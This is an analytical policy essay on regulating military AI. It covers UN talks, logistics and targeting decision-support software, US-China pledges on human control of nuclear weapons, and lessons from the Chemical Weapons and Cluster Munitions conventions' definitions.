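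*UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that the United States did not attend the talks, where delegates heard about Maven. Many governments and campaigners warned that faster decisions leave less time for informed judgement and could lead to unintended escalation or civilian deaths. They proposed remedies ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia firmly opposed anything binding, and most participants could agree only that further talks would be useful.

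Resolution 80/58 required only a factual summary from the meeting. An article in the Small Wars Journal (2026) notes the irony that these "informal exchanges" were the most formal UN process on military AI so far. GCSP's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) says they could be the start of a single permanent forum, but expects the great powers' reluctance and the number of competing initiatives to make that difficult.

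The UN again adopted a resolution from South Korea and the Netherlands in autumn 2026, according to the South Korean government's *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026). The announcement's keywords include "structured dialogue", which suggests more regular meetings rather than negotiations on rules.

### What logistics and planning software does

Armies have long used AI for logistics. According to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, American forces used a program called DART to plan transport during the Gulf crisis of 1991. It scheduled up to 50,000 vehicles, people and pieces of cargo at once, and took hours to produce plans that had previously taken weeks. DART did not select targets, but an army that can plan its deployment in hours may be ready to fight sooner.

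Supply forecasting estimates how much fuel, ammunition and equipment a unit will need before the unit asks for it. An estimate that is too low may stop an advance or change how a unit attacks. Suppose a forecasting error leaves an airbase short of small guided bombs but well supplied with large ones. Its aircraft may then hit a building with a large bomb and kill more people in the houses next door than a small one would have. The commander would still have to judge whether the expected harm was excessive, but would have fewer types of bomb to choose from.

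Predictive maintenance software looks for signs that a part will fail, so that mechanics can replace it before it does. The US Air Force uses one such program, PANDA (Predictive Analytics and Decision Assistant). In a hypothetical fleet of 100 aircraft, if the software raised the number ready to fly from 60 to 70, and each flew two missions a day, the fleet could fly 20 more missions daily. Software that does not control weapons can therefore increase the number of attacks.

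Wood and colleagues also describe how these programs can go wrong. When an aircraft is lost in a catastrophic failure, its data is often lost too, so a program trained on the surviving records may learn least about the worst failures. An enemy can create conditions that don't appear in past data. Commanders may want only basic maintenance on vehicles they expect to lose soon, and a program trained on normal schedules may handle that badly.

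AI can also extend the range of aircraft. Airbus has demonstrated a system that refuels several uncrewed aircraft in a single operation. Wood and colleagues think such systems raise mainly technical questions, apart from the possible danger to civilian aircraft and people on the ground.

Course-of-action planning is closer to the fighting. The software generates, evaluates and ranks possible plans for a commander. In Gamebreaker, a related American research programme that began in 2020, researchers used commercial wargames to train AI to find strategies that human commanders might overlook. A system can discover such strategies by playing millions of games, but its users may not be able to tell why it prefers one plan or whether the plan would work outside the game. Without any change in its code, the same planning software can do logistics by proposing a road for a supply convoy and recommend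 a target by proposing to destroy a bridge to delay the enemy's convoy.

Even office software can create legal risks. The Pentagon uses GAMECHANGER to search its large collection of policies and find conflicts between them. Wood and colleagues consider this narrow use fairly safe, but they warn that a language model asked to summarize these policies might replace a legal term with an everyday synonym. Soldiers who followed the summary could then break the law.

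The Political Declaration covers all of these programs. The REAIM documents and the resolutions almost certainly do too, apart from disputes about civilian suppliers. The UN characterization and Directive 3000.09 would cover very few of them, mainly those built into a weapon. Being covered by the declaration makes little difference for PANDA, because the declaration calls for testing and training that any competent air force would want anyway. It could matter more for a program that ranks plans of attack, since the commander may be in a hurry and can't easily tell from the ranking whether the program is wrong.

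### Does logistics AI need arms control?

The case against including logistics is strong. Vaynman and Volpe plausibly assume that states gain little from mutual restraint in logistics, and much of this software has close civilian equivalents, which would put it in their "dead zone" for inspections. A bad maintenance program also usually harms the army's own crews most directly, which gives the army a reason to fix it. That incentive is weaker for targeting software, because the people it wrongly identifies are on the other side.

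The argument for covering logistics is that it affects the pace and scale of attacks. Targeting software can produce far more targets than analysts used to find, but an army still needs aircraft, fuel and bombs to attack them. American forces could not have kept up their rate of strikes on Iran without an efficient supply system. If software removes the limits on both finding targets and supplying forces, the remaining bottleneck may be the time people need to check targets, and commanders will then be under pressure to shorten it.

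That is a real danger, but it doesn't follow that states should limit logistics software. The same argument would apply to trucks, tanker aircraft and larger warehouses, which also let an army attack more often. If governments want fewer attacks, they could limit missiles or bombers, which outsiders can at least count. If they want attacks to be checked more carefully, they could require armies to add reviewers when they add targets. Either measure would work whether the extra capacity came from AI or from more mechanics.

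The danger of unintended war is harder to dismiss. If planning programs on both sides advise moving forces early in a crisis, each side may mistake the other's preparations for an attack. States can reduce this risk by telling each other about large troop movements, as European governments have long done for military exercises, and they can do so without agreeing on what software recommended a movement.

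So ordinary logistics programs mostly need good engineering and internal testing. The exception is a program whose output helps an officer choose a target or a weapon, or estimate how many civilians an attack would harm. A stock forecast usually does none of these, but it helps choose a weapon when it is part of a tool that matches bombs to targets. A rule could cover that use without covering all logistics software.

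### SIPRI's three options for decision support

Blanchard and Bruun set out three ways for governments to deal with decision-support systems internationally. They don't recommend one because they think the similarities and differences between these systems and autonomous weapons could justify any of the three. In their view, the choice depends largely on political appetite.

Governments could add decision support to the talks on autonomous weapons. Delegates have spent a decade discussing human control and accountability, and the same law governs attacks in both cases. But they have mostly treated the underlying technology as irrelevant, since an autonomous weapon doesn't need AI. Blanchard and Bruun worry that delegates would overlook problems specific to AI and its data, along with lessons from fields such as healthcare and policing. Delegates would also have to choose between covering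 only a small set of programs that resemble autonomous weapons and taking on a subject so large that discussion would be superficial or very slow. Another obstacle since November 2026 is that the group's members couldn't agree to make even an instrument on autonomous weapons binding.

A new process would give decision support its own agenda. It could take place in the General Assembly's First Committee, at the REAIM summits, or in a separate working group under the CCW experts. It could cover privacy and human rights, which the autonomous weapons talks have largely neglected. It would take time, money and expertise, because governments would first have to agree on what to discuss and then commission research on it. They might also end up with contradictory rules. A Patriot battery, for example, could fall under one set of rules in auto-fire mode and another in manual mode.

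Where such a process took place would matter a great deal, because a working group under the CCW would inherit the consensus rule, while the General Assembly can decide by vote. The Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty that way in 2013, after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus in the negotiations. But a treaty doesn't bind states that don't join it, and the two governments whose targeting software has attracted the most attention, Israel and the United States, both voted against the 2025 resolution.

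The remaining option is to take no specific approach and rely on documents about military AI in general. This is flexible, needs no new forum, and is roughly what governments had done by the end of 2026. But these documents lack detail. A principle such as "appropriate human involvement" applies to both Lavender and a payroll program, and it doesn't specify how long an analyst should spend on a name or what to check.

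A separate General Assembly process on decision support in targeting looks like the best of these options if governments keep its subject narrow. It would take longer than another declaration, but the existing declarations cover such decision support, and another one would add little unless it contained specific duties.

### Where three proposals draw the line

A narrower process still needs a definition. One proposal comes from the advocacy group Article 36. Its paper *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, by Richard Moyes and Albane Guyot, addresses systems that process data to "generate, identify or recommend targets for possible attack". Moyes and Guyot want states to stop using AI as a basis for target recommendations until there are rules for it. They say the rules should prevent AI from being the "primary basis for life and death decisions", make its use traceable, and require states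 to disclose which targeting functions they use and what harm results. They also want people to have a right to keep their personal data out of these systems.

This boundary follows what the software does, so it includes target lists and leaves out maintenance. The word "primary" would cause trouble, though, because an army could say that an officer's judgement was the primary basis for an attack even if the officer had spent 20 seconds on it. The traceability rule would be needed to prove otherwise. It is also hard to see how people could use the right to refuse against an enemy's intelligence service, which collects data without asking. The right is more realistic as a duty on companies that hold the data, and Moyes and Guyot want companies to protect it. They also say that the pattern so far has been more attacks with very little human evaluation. That is consistent with the officers'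 accounts from Gaza but goes beyond what anyone has established about Iran.

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) proposes additional oversight for systems that meet two criteria. First, the system must depend on machine learning or similar methods in a way that creates risks such as failing in unfamiliar conditions or changing after deployment. Second, at least one function that needs those methods must contribute to decisions or advice on lethal force, "with or without human oversight".

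That last phrase closes the confirmation-button loophole, because adding a person's approval doesn't take the system outside the definition. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list Lavender and Maven as examples but leave out the original Israeli Harpy, because a simple radar-seeking weapon from the 1980s behaves predictably. The UN characterization is nearly the reverse, since it covers a weapon that works like the Harpy and leaves out Lavender.

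The definition is described as behaviour-based, but its first criterion depends partly on how engineers built the system. An army could replace a machine-learning model with a hand-written formula that gives people points for changing phones or sharing a chat group with a suspect. The formula would fall outside the definition, although it could make many of the same mistakes. Singling out machine learning makes sense for rules about testing, because a formula is easier to inspect, but there is much less reason to do so for rules about how carefully an officer must check a name.

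Wood and colleagues want governments to debate particular types of system instead of setting a single rule for AI, which they say has too many uses for one, like electricity or the combustion engine. This approach suits logistics well. A maintenance program needs tests for missing data, while a refuelling system needs safe distances from civilian aircraft, and a treaty on targeting would offer little guidance on either.

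Wood and colleagues' approach works less well for large platforms. Palantir's MetaConstellation, one of their own examples, combines image recognition, text analysis, automatic alerts and question answering. A rule for each part could miss errors that arise when one part passes its results to the next. They also acknowledge that the context and limits of use usually matter more than the system itself. For Lavender, that context would include the threshold score that officers chose.

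| System | UN characterization | Article 36's proposed rules | Simmons-Edler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older loitering munition that hunts radars | Covered | Left to the group's separate proposals on autonomous weapons | Outside, because it behaves predictably |
| Lavender | Outside | Covered | Covered |
| Target list from a hand-written formula | Outside | Unclear, depending on what counts as AI | Outside |
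| Machine-learning planner that suggests which bridge to destroy | Outside | Covered | Covered |
| Predictive maintenance | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Machine-learning forecast used to match bombs to targets | Outside | Unclear, because it recommends a weapon rather than a target | Probably covered |

The forecast in the last row is the hardest to classify. Article 36's wording would need to mention the choice of weapon to cover it reliably. The second criterion of Simmons-Edler and colleagues covers it more easily, but "contributes to" is loose enough that a campaigner could also apply it to the forecast that determined which bombs reached the base a month earlier. A workable rule could start when an officer uses the forecast to plan a particular attack, because that officer can be identified and required to check it.

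## US and Chinese pledges on human control of nuclear weapons

The declarations on military AI cover thousands of programs but require little of any of them. The United States and China have also made a pledge that covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported the same pledge in *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), but worded it as "human control, instead of AI, over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

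Both versions concern the decision to use nuclear weapons and don't mention the systems that warn of an attack or the advice a leader receives. The American readout separately says that the two countries should develop other military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", but this wording doesn't prohibit anything.

The two wordings also differ slightly in scope. The American sentence doesn't mention AI, so it would cover even a simple machine that launches missiles by a fixed rule. The Chinese version contrasts people with AI, and a government could argue that such a machine isn't AI. This difference rests on three words in a news agency's English report and shouldn't be given too much weight, but such a machine is plausible. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system meant to pass launch authority to officers in a bunker if its sensors detected nuclear explosions and it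 lost contact with the leadership. Soviet planners reportedly considered a version without the officers.

### From sensor to launch

A leader's decision comes near the end of a chain that armed forces call nuclear command, control and communications. In the American chain, which is the best documented, infrared satellites detect the hot exhaust of a rocket soon after launch, and ground radars detect the missile some minutes later. Officers judge whether the signals mean an attack. Commanders then brief the president and present options that planners prepared in advance. If the president orders a strike, the military sends a short coded message to the crews, who check that it is genuine before launching.

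A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a nearby submarine can take less than half that time. A president who wants to fire American land-based missiles before incoming warheads destroy them may have only a few minutes to decide.

| Link | Where militaries use AI or might use it | Does the 2024 pledge cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors and early warning | Distinguishing rocket exhaust from fires or sunlight | No |
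| Threat assessment | Combining data from many sensors and scoring how likely an attack is | No |
| Options put to the leader | Comparing plans, predicting damage and the enemy's response | No |
| The order | Neither government says it wants AI here | Yes |
| Transmission and launch | Routing messages around damaged links, detecting intruders in the network | Unclear |

The last row is unclear because a machine that passes on a genuine order hasn't decided anything, but if it sent a false order, it would cause a launch that no human had chosen. The middle column mostly lists uses that officials and researchers have discussed, since governments keep the details of these systems secret. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2024 that AI would help with nuclear decision-making but must never make the decisions, which is consistent with the pledge.

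China's concerns extend beyond the final decision. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes a 2021 Chinese position paper warning that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation" and escalate conflicts. Miscalculation usually begins with what leaders believe is happening, which depends on the steps before the final decision.

### A false warning that keeps the pledge

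Suppose a satellite detects bright points of sunlight reflecting off high clouds above an enemy's missile fields. A program examines the signal and reports a 99.9% probability of an attack.

A good program could produce that figure. It might flag 99% of real attacks and only 0.1% of harmless signals. Nobody has data from a real nuclear missile attack, so its developers would have to train it on simulations. If half of those were attacks, 990 of every 991 flags would be correct, which gives the 99.9%. Attacks are far rarer outside the simulator. If one in 100,000 unusual signals is an attack, a flagged signal has about a 1% chance of being one. In a severe crisis, a leader might reasonably put the starting figure at one in 100, and the chance would then be about 91%. The program would report 99.9% in both cases, although the leader should respond to them very differently.

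The leader in this example has six minutes. The screen shows a score of 99.9%, and the first option listed is to launch the land-based missiles before they are lost. The leader orders the launch. Because a human controlled the decision, the country has kept its pledge. But the program's score was the main reason for the decision, and planning software put the most dangerous option first. Automation bias makes the score hard to overrule, and the leader has nothing to compare it with until radar data arrives.

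On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles and rated the warning as highly reliable. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, partly because he didn't think the United States would start a war with only five missiles. Sunlight on clouds had probably caused the false alarm. Petrov only assessed warnings, so a pledge like the one made in Lima would have allowed the Soviet Union to replace him with a program.

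Better software might also have recognized the sunlight and never raised the alarm. If the program in the example flagged only 0.001% of harmless signals, a flag in quiet times would mean about a 50% probability of a real attack instead of 1%. That would still be a poor basis for starting a nuclear war, but the program would raise a hundred times fewer false alarms. A ban on AI in early warning would prevent that improvement, so a rule for early warning should probably focus on how people use the program's output.

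### Western policies and the failed NPT text

Some Western commitments cover more of the chain. In a joint paper for members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 2022, the United States, Britain and France promised human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. "Informing" should include threat assessment, and "executing" should include transmission. But "involvement" is a weak requirement, because an officer who reads the 99.9% off a screen and repeats it to the leader is involved.

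In the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025, the US Congress declared that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checks that an order is genuine and the principle that people must act to carry out the president's decision. The provision is a statement of policy that addresses the final steps of a launch and doesn't mention early warning. In its 2022 defence AI strategy, Britain promised to keep human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times, however it uses AI in its strategic systems. That leaves room for AI everywhere except in the political decision. France took part in the 2022 joint paper, and its president alone can order a nuclear strike.

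Attempts at wider agreement have gone badly. In 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications, but the United States and Russia voted against it. At the NPT's review conference in 2026, proposals for human control over the same systems at first had unusually broad support (Sethi and Samudra, 2026). The final draft omitted this language, although only Russia had opposed it in earlier drafts, according to InDepthNews.

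Even with the AI text omitted, the conference ended without an agreed document. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* records that it was the third in a row to do so. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* reports that a major reason was a sentence saying Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, which the United States insisted on and Iran refused. The AI text might therefore well have failed even if Russia had accepted it.

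### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

Xi paid a state visit to Washington in September 2026, and the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and announced that both leaders had agreed to use this name. But the Chinese list of outcomes, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), uses the term "AI" throughout. The American fact sheet doesn't define an "incident", and Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what each side would tell the other.

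Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's written account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), contains one sentence on AI, attributed to Xi, about safety risks and human control. Speaking on television the next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a much more specific agreement, which Reuters reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's account doesn't mention an agreement on military decisions.

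| Source | Form | Wording on human control | Decisions it names |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, September | Written | "AI must be kept under human control" | None |
| China, 19 November | Written | Both countries should ensure AI "always remains under human control" | None |
| Bessent, 20 November | Spoken | Humans should "always be involved" | "any military decisions" made by AI |
| Bessent, same interview | Spoken | AI should not be "autonomous" | "major military actions" |
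| Bessent, same interview | Spoken | No launch "without a human being involved" | A "major military operation" |

Bessent's three versions would have very different effects. Requiring people to take part in any military decision that AI makes would rule out autonomous weapons that the Pentagon's directive allows, because people would have to take part when a weapon chooses its target. If the limit applies only to major actions, those weapons could be legal in small numbers. A general might satisfy the last version by approving a campaign at the start and leaving every later target to software. A system like Maven would be acceptable under all three as long as someone approves each strike.

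It isn't clear which version, if any, China accepted. Bessent, who runs the Treasury rather than the armed forces, was speaking from memory in an interview that also covered chip sales. According to the headline of Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) on the TechRadar website, neither side has explained how the agreement will work. Until a written text appears, the 2024 sentence is a firmer commitment than anything said in Shenzhen, though it covers much less. A nuclear strike would count as a major military action under any interpretation, but the pledge on nuclear weapons doesn't appear in Xinhua's September list or its November report.

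Russia has been largely absent from these exchanges, although it has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump and Xi also agreed a joint declaration with Vladimir Putin. The three reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but gave no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) lists UN reform, fuel supplies and international courts as the other subjects, but not AI.

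### Is a narrow pledge worth having?

The main argument for the Lima pledge is that the two countries agreed to it at all. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* reports that China had resisted nuclear arms talks for months beforehand. In remarks archived by the American Presidency Project, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the pledge was the first such statement by the two countries and showed that rivals could still manage risks together. It was easy to accept because it covered only the final decision to use nuclear weapons and didn't require either side to reveal its warning systems, count its warheads or stop buying software. The pledge also gives officers and officials in both countries something to cite if anyone proposes to automate a launch.

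The same facts support the case against the pledge. It was easy to accept because there is no public evidence that either government wanted to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Neither can check whether the other is keeping the pledge, since the relevant software is among a state's most secret. The pledge might even do some harm if leaders think it has dealt with the nuclear risk from AI. AI is more likely to contribute to a nuclear war through a bad warning or a badly ranked list of options than by making the decision itself.

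Lonergan thinks the September arrangements should be judged as confidence-building measures rather than arms control, because they restrict nobody's AI and have no means of verification or enforcement. Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps that help rivals understand each other and avoid escalating by accident. The 2024 pledge fits that description too, and by that standard it is a modest success, though each side learns little about the other from a pledge that rules out only the least likely danger.

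A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a model for covering the earlier links without defining AI. Each side agreed to notify the other immediately if its warning systems detected unidentified objects, or signs of interference, that could create a risk of nuclear war. This duty depended on the event, so it applied whatever equipment had raised the alarm. Washington and Beijing could define "incident" in the same way for their new channel, and each could promise not to treat an attack as confirmed until a second, independent type of sensor had detected it. The leader in the false-warning example would then have had to wait for the radars. A government that fears losing its land-based missiles while it waits would find this promise harder to make than the one in Lima. China has less reason to refuse if it can rely on missiles that would survive a first strike. In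 September, the Chinese and American militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", which would be a natural place for a duty to report false alarms.

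## Chemical weapons and cluster munitions: two older ways to draw the line

The 1971 agreement on nuclear false alarms didn't need to define a weapon because an event triggered the duty it imposed. A treaty that bans a weapon has to identify what states must give up, including versions nobody has invented yet, without also banning useful things that resemble it. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bases its definition mainly on what a chemical is for. The Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 bans a broad class of munitions and then lists the technical features that exempt a munition from the ban.

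### When a chemical becomes a weapon

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes, whatever its origin or method of production. Every toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The broad definition covers new poisons that chemists might invent to get around a list of named ones. The exception keeps the treaty from shutting down much of industry, and it allows water suppliers to disinfect drinking water with chlorine, which killed soldiers in the First World War.

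The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research and medicine, as well as protection against chemical weapons. Armies may also use toxic chemicals in ways that don't rely on their toxicity as a method of warfare, for example as rocket fuel. The last permitted purpose is law enforcement. The "types and quantities" of a chemical must also be consistent with the purpose a government declares. A laboratory that tests gas masks can justify a few grams of nerve agent but not several tonnes.

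Article II is much narrower about equipment, which counts as a chemical weapon only if it is "specifically designed" for direct use with chemical munitions. A lorry that can carry either gas shells or food does not qualify, so even this broad definition leaves out most military logistics.

Inspectors can't visit every factory that handles poisonous chemicals, so the treaty has three lists, called schedules, that mainly determine what states must declare and what inspectors check. Costanzi and Koblentz (2020) explain in *Updating the CWC* that Schedule 1 is for chemicals with few or no uses except as weapons or their ingredients. The chemicals on Schedules 2 and 3 have more uses outside weapons, and industry uses those on Schedule 3 widely. Chemicals that aren't on any schedule, such as chlorine, can still be chemical weapons.

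### Novichok

The Soviet Union developed the Novichok nerve agents during the Cold War. Western governments knew about them by the 1990s but didn't try to have them listed in the Chemical Weapons Convention, because naming them could have exposed intelligence sources and drawn other states' attention to a new class of poison. The convention's original schedules therefore omitted them.

On 4 March 2018 someone used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter. That June, the same nerve agent, in a discarded perfume bottle, poisoned two residents of nearby Amesbury, and one of them, Dawn Sturgess, died. Britain accused Russia, which denied involvement. The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules did not list the nerve agent, but it was still a chemical weapon under Article II, because poisoning someone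 is not a permitted purpose.

Listing the Novichoks in Schedule 1 brought them under its inspection rules. States have to describe any facility that makes a Schedule 1 chemical, declare the planned work each year and admit inspectors. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine are exempt. States didn't have to declare facilities they had dismantled before the listing took effect. In April 2018 Russia announced that it would demolish the research centre at Shikhany where, according to former Soviet scientists, the Novichoks were first developed. Costanzi and Koblentz point out that if Russia finished the demolition before that date, it would never have to declare the site under the new rules.

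Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two families of molecules. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, calculates that their wording covered about 300 billion possible structures, not counting some further variants. With wording this wide, a chemist can't escape the rule by making a small change to a listed molecule. Russia objected that some of the structures covered might not be very toxic. Its own proposal named only seven molecules from the same families, along with several other chemicals. In November 2019, after Russia dropped one disputed group, the members adopted both proposals by consensus. The change took effect on 7 June 2020, 27 months after the Salisbury attack, and was the first ever made to the schedules.

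The expanded list was out of date within three months. In August 2020 someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with another Novichok, which had features of two of the new entries but belonged to neither. Kelle concludes that no list will ever be complete. The purpose test covered this agent too, but it didn't lead to anyone being held responsible. In October 2021, 45 states put formal questions to Russia, which replied with a long set of documents that didn't answer them. When Kelle wrote, no state had requested a challenge inspection, the treaty's strongest tool for checking compliance.

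### The law-enforcement exception

How strict the purpose test is depends on its list of permitted purposes, and one item, "law enforcement including domestic riot control", is vague. Tear gas clearly qualifies, because the treaty defines riot control agents as unlisted chemicals whose irritating or disabling effects disappear soon after exposure ends. But "including" implies that police may use other chemicals, and Article II doesn't specify which.

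In October 2002 Russian special forces ended a siege at a Moscow theatre by releasing an aerosol of chemicals that act on the central nervous system. The hostages were freed, but 125 people died from the chemicals, according to the Arms Control Association's *Arias Appointed for Second Term at OPCW*. The OPCW's scientific advisers have explained that such deaths are likely because an aerosol spreads unevenly, people react differently to the same dose, and police need it to work quickly. This leaves little margin between a dose that knocks people out and one that kills them.

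The exception could also help a state prepare for war, because a government could develop and stockpile these chemicals, and build devices to spray them, in the name of policing. According to the US government's *Condition 10(C) Report*, the United States led an effort to narrow the exception partly out of concern that Iran and Russia were pursuing these chemicals for offensive purposes.

That effort succeeded in December 2021, nineteen years after the siege. The OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021) declares such use "inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". Members adopted it by 85 votes to 10, with 33 abstentions. China and Russia voted against it. The understanding applies only to aerosols, so it leaves open whether police may inject the same chemicals with a dart.

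Russia's envoy, Alexander Shulgin, complained that the decision contradicts the convention and doesn't name the chemicals it bans, TASS reported. He said there were about 10,000 such substances, many with uses in farming and medicine. The complaint about names is weak, because the purpose test has never depended on a list, and the decision bans a way of using these chemicals rather than the chemicals themselves. His objection that the decision contradicts the convention is stronger, because Article II permits law enforcement without mentioning aerosols, and an interpretation passed by majority vote carries less weight than one all the members share.

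### Negotiating Article 2(2)(c)

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions, often by the hundred. It endangers civilians during the attack because it covers a wide area, and for years afterwards because some submunitions fail to explode and act like landmines. Israel used cluster munitions heavily in southern Lebanon in 2006. CCW members couldn't reach consensus that year on negotiating a treaty on them, so Norway started separate talks.

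Borrie (2008), in *How the Cluster Munition Ban Was Won*, describes how the definition of a cluster munition emerged. In February 2007, 46 governments promised to ban cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". That wording left room to argue that some cluster munitions were acceptable. The countries leading the talks then removed the phrase from the draft definition, so it covered every munition with explosive submunitions unless the text excluded it. A government that wanted to keep a weapon had to justify excluding it.

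Britain, France, Germany, Japan and other American allies wanted exclusions for weapons they owned or hoped to buy. A larger group of mostly developing countries, including Lebanon, Costa Rica and Indonesia, wanted none, and other delegates called them the "teetotallers". Some of the American allies thought a self-destruct mechanism should be enough to exclude a weapon. A report presented at a meeting in Vienna in December 2007 damaged their case. It covered the M85, a submunition that comes in versions with such a mechanism, and combined test results with surveys of what the M85 had left behind in Lebanon. Borrie thinks the report showed that these weapons should not be treated as acceptable.

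The final negotiations took place in Dublin in May 2008. Don MacKay, the New Zealand ambassador in charge of the definition, questioned each government in front of the Red Cross and campaigners about the humanitarian effects of the exclusion it wanted. He often asked a former British soldier who specialised in unexploded munitions for a technical opinion. According to Borrie, many people in the room knew that most of the proposed criteria were excuses for keeping existing stockpiles. Towards the end of the first week, MacKay proposed an exclusion with four conditions.

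A weight condition came later. UNIDIR's *Unacceptable Harm*, a history of the talks, traces it to Ove Dullum, a Norwegian defence scientist who wanted a simpler definition with fewer loopholes. French military advisers realised that a weight limit might also let them keep a weapon for attacking runways. France and Norway both wanted to protect munitions with sensors, such as the French-Swedish BONUS shell.

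On 30 May, 107 states adopted the treaty. It defines a cluster munition as one that releases explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each. Article 2(2)(c) excludes a munition that, "in order to avoid indiscriminate area effects" and the danger from unexploded submunitions, meets all of these conditions:

1. It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
2. Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
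3. Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
4. Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
5. Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature, such as a battery that runs out.

A munition that fails any one of them is banned unless another exclusion applies, such as the one for munitions designed exclusively for air defence.

China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States stayed out of the Norwegian process. The CCW held its own talks on cluster munitions at the same time, and in January 2008 the one-page working definition in those talks contained 40 sets of square brackets and could be read in more than 50 ways.

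### Sensors as a condition of legality

The third condition describes sensor-fuzed munitions, which armies use mainly against tanks. The German SMArt 155 is an artillery shell that releases two submunitions. Each comes down by parachute and searches up to 35,000 square metres in a narrowing spiral, using infrared sensors and radar. If it detects an object that matches a stored profile, it fires a metal slug at the object without anyone approving the target. Otherwise it destroys itself, and if that fails, its battery runs down.

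The treaty therefore makes a kind of autonomous targeting one of the conditions for keeping a weapon legal. Under the UN characterization, the same ability would count towards classifying the shell as an autonomous weapon, unless its crew had determined the specific tanks to be hit. The two texts differ because delegates in Dublin wanted to stop armies from scattering explosives blindly, which a sensor helps prevent, while delegates in Geneva are concerned about who chooses the target.

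Jenzen-Jones (2021), in *Munitions Employing Sensor-fuzed Submunitions*, applied the treaty's definition to five of these weapons. All five meet the condition on sensors.

| Munition | Submunitions | Weight of each | Does the treaty ban it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMArt 155 (Germany) | 2 | 6–7 kg | No |
| 155 BONUS (France and Sweden) | 2 | 6.5 kg | No |
| M898 SADARM (United States) | 2 | 13.6 kg | No |
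| CBU-105 (United States) | 40 | 3.4 kg | Yes, too many and too light |
| RBK-500 SPBE-D (Russia) | 15 | 17.3 kg | Yes, too many |

The Russian submunition also comes in a rocket that carries only five, and Jenzen-Jones concludes that the treaty doesn't ban the rocket. His conclusion depends on the submunitions deactivating themselves, which he could not confirm.

### Did the exclusion follow the harm?

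The case for the exclusion is that its conditions address the two ways cluster munitions hurt civilians: they explode over a wide area, and they leave unexploded submunitions behind. A sensor aims each submunition at a single object. The limit on numbers and the two electronic safeguards reduce how many live submunitions remain on the ground. If a conventional cluster bomb releases 200 submunitions and 5% fail, it leaves ten. A shell with two submunitions can leave at most two, even if both safeguards fail.

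Critics quoted by Jenzen-Jones call the limits on number and weight largely arbitrary. The example above suggests that this criticism is too strong for the limit on number, although an army can get around that limit by firing more shells. Twenty SMArt shells legally release as many submunitions as one banned CBU-105. The minimum weight is harder to defend. A CBU-105 contains ten canisters of four submunitions each, and American planners have considered dropping the canisters singly. One canister would still be illegal only because each submunition is about 600 grams too light, and that weight makes little difference to a civilian.

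The conditions also leave out some things that matter to civilians. The treaty sets no standard for how accurately the shell or bomb arrives over the target area, and by that measure the banned CBU-105 is the best of the five. A submunition has to detect a single object but doesn't have to distinguish an army truck from a civilian one, and older models are bad at telling them apart. The treaty requires the safeguards but sets no maximum failure rate. An American airman who called in the CBU-105 in Iraq in 2003 credited it with a "zero dud rate", which Jenzen-Jones says is clearly wrong. In 2008 the Pentagon instead chose a performance standard that would have allowed no more than 1% of submunitions to fail from 2019, but it dropped this requirement in 2017.

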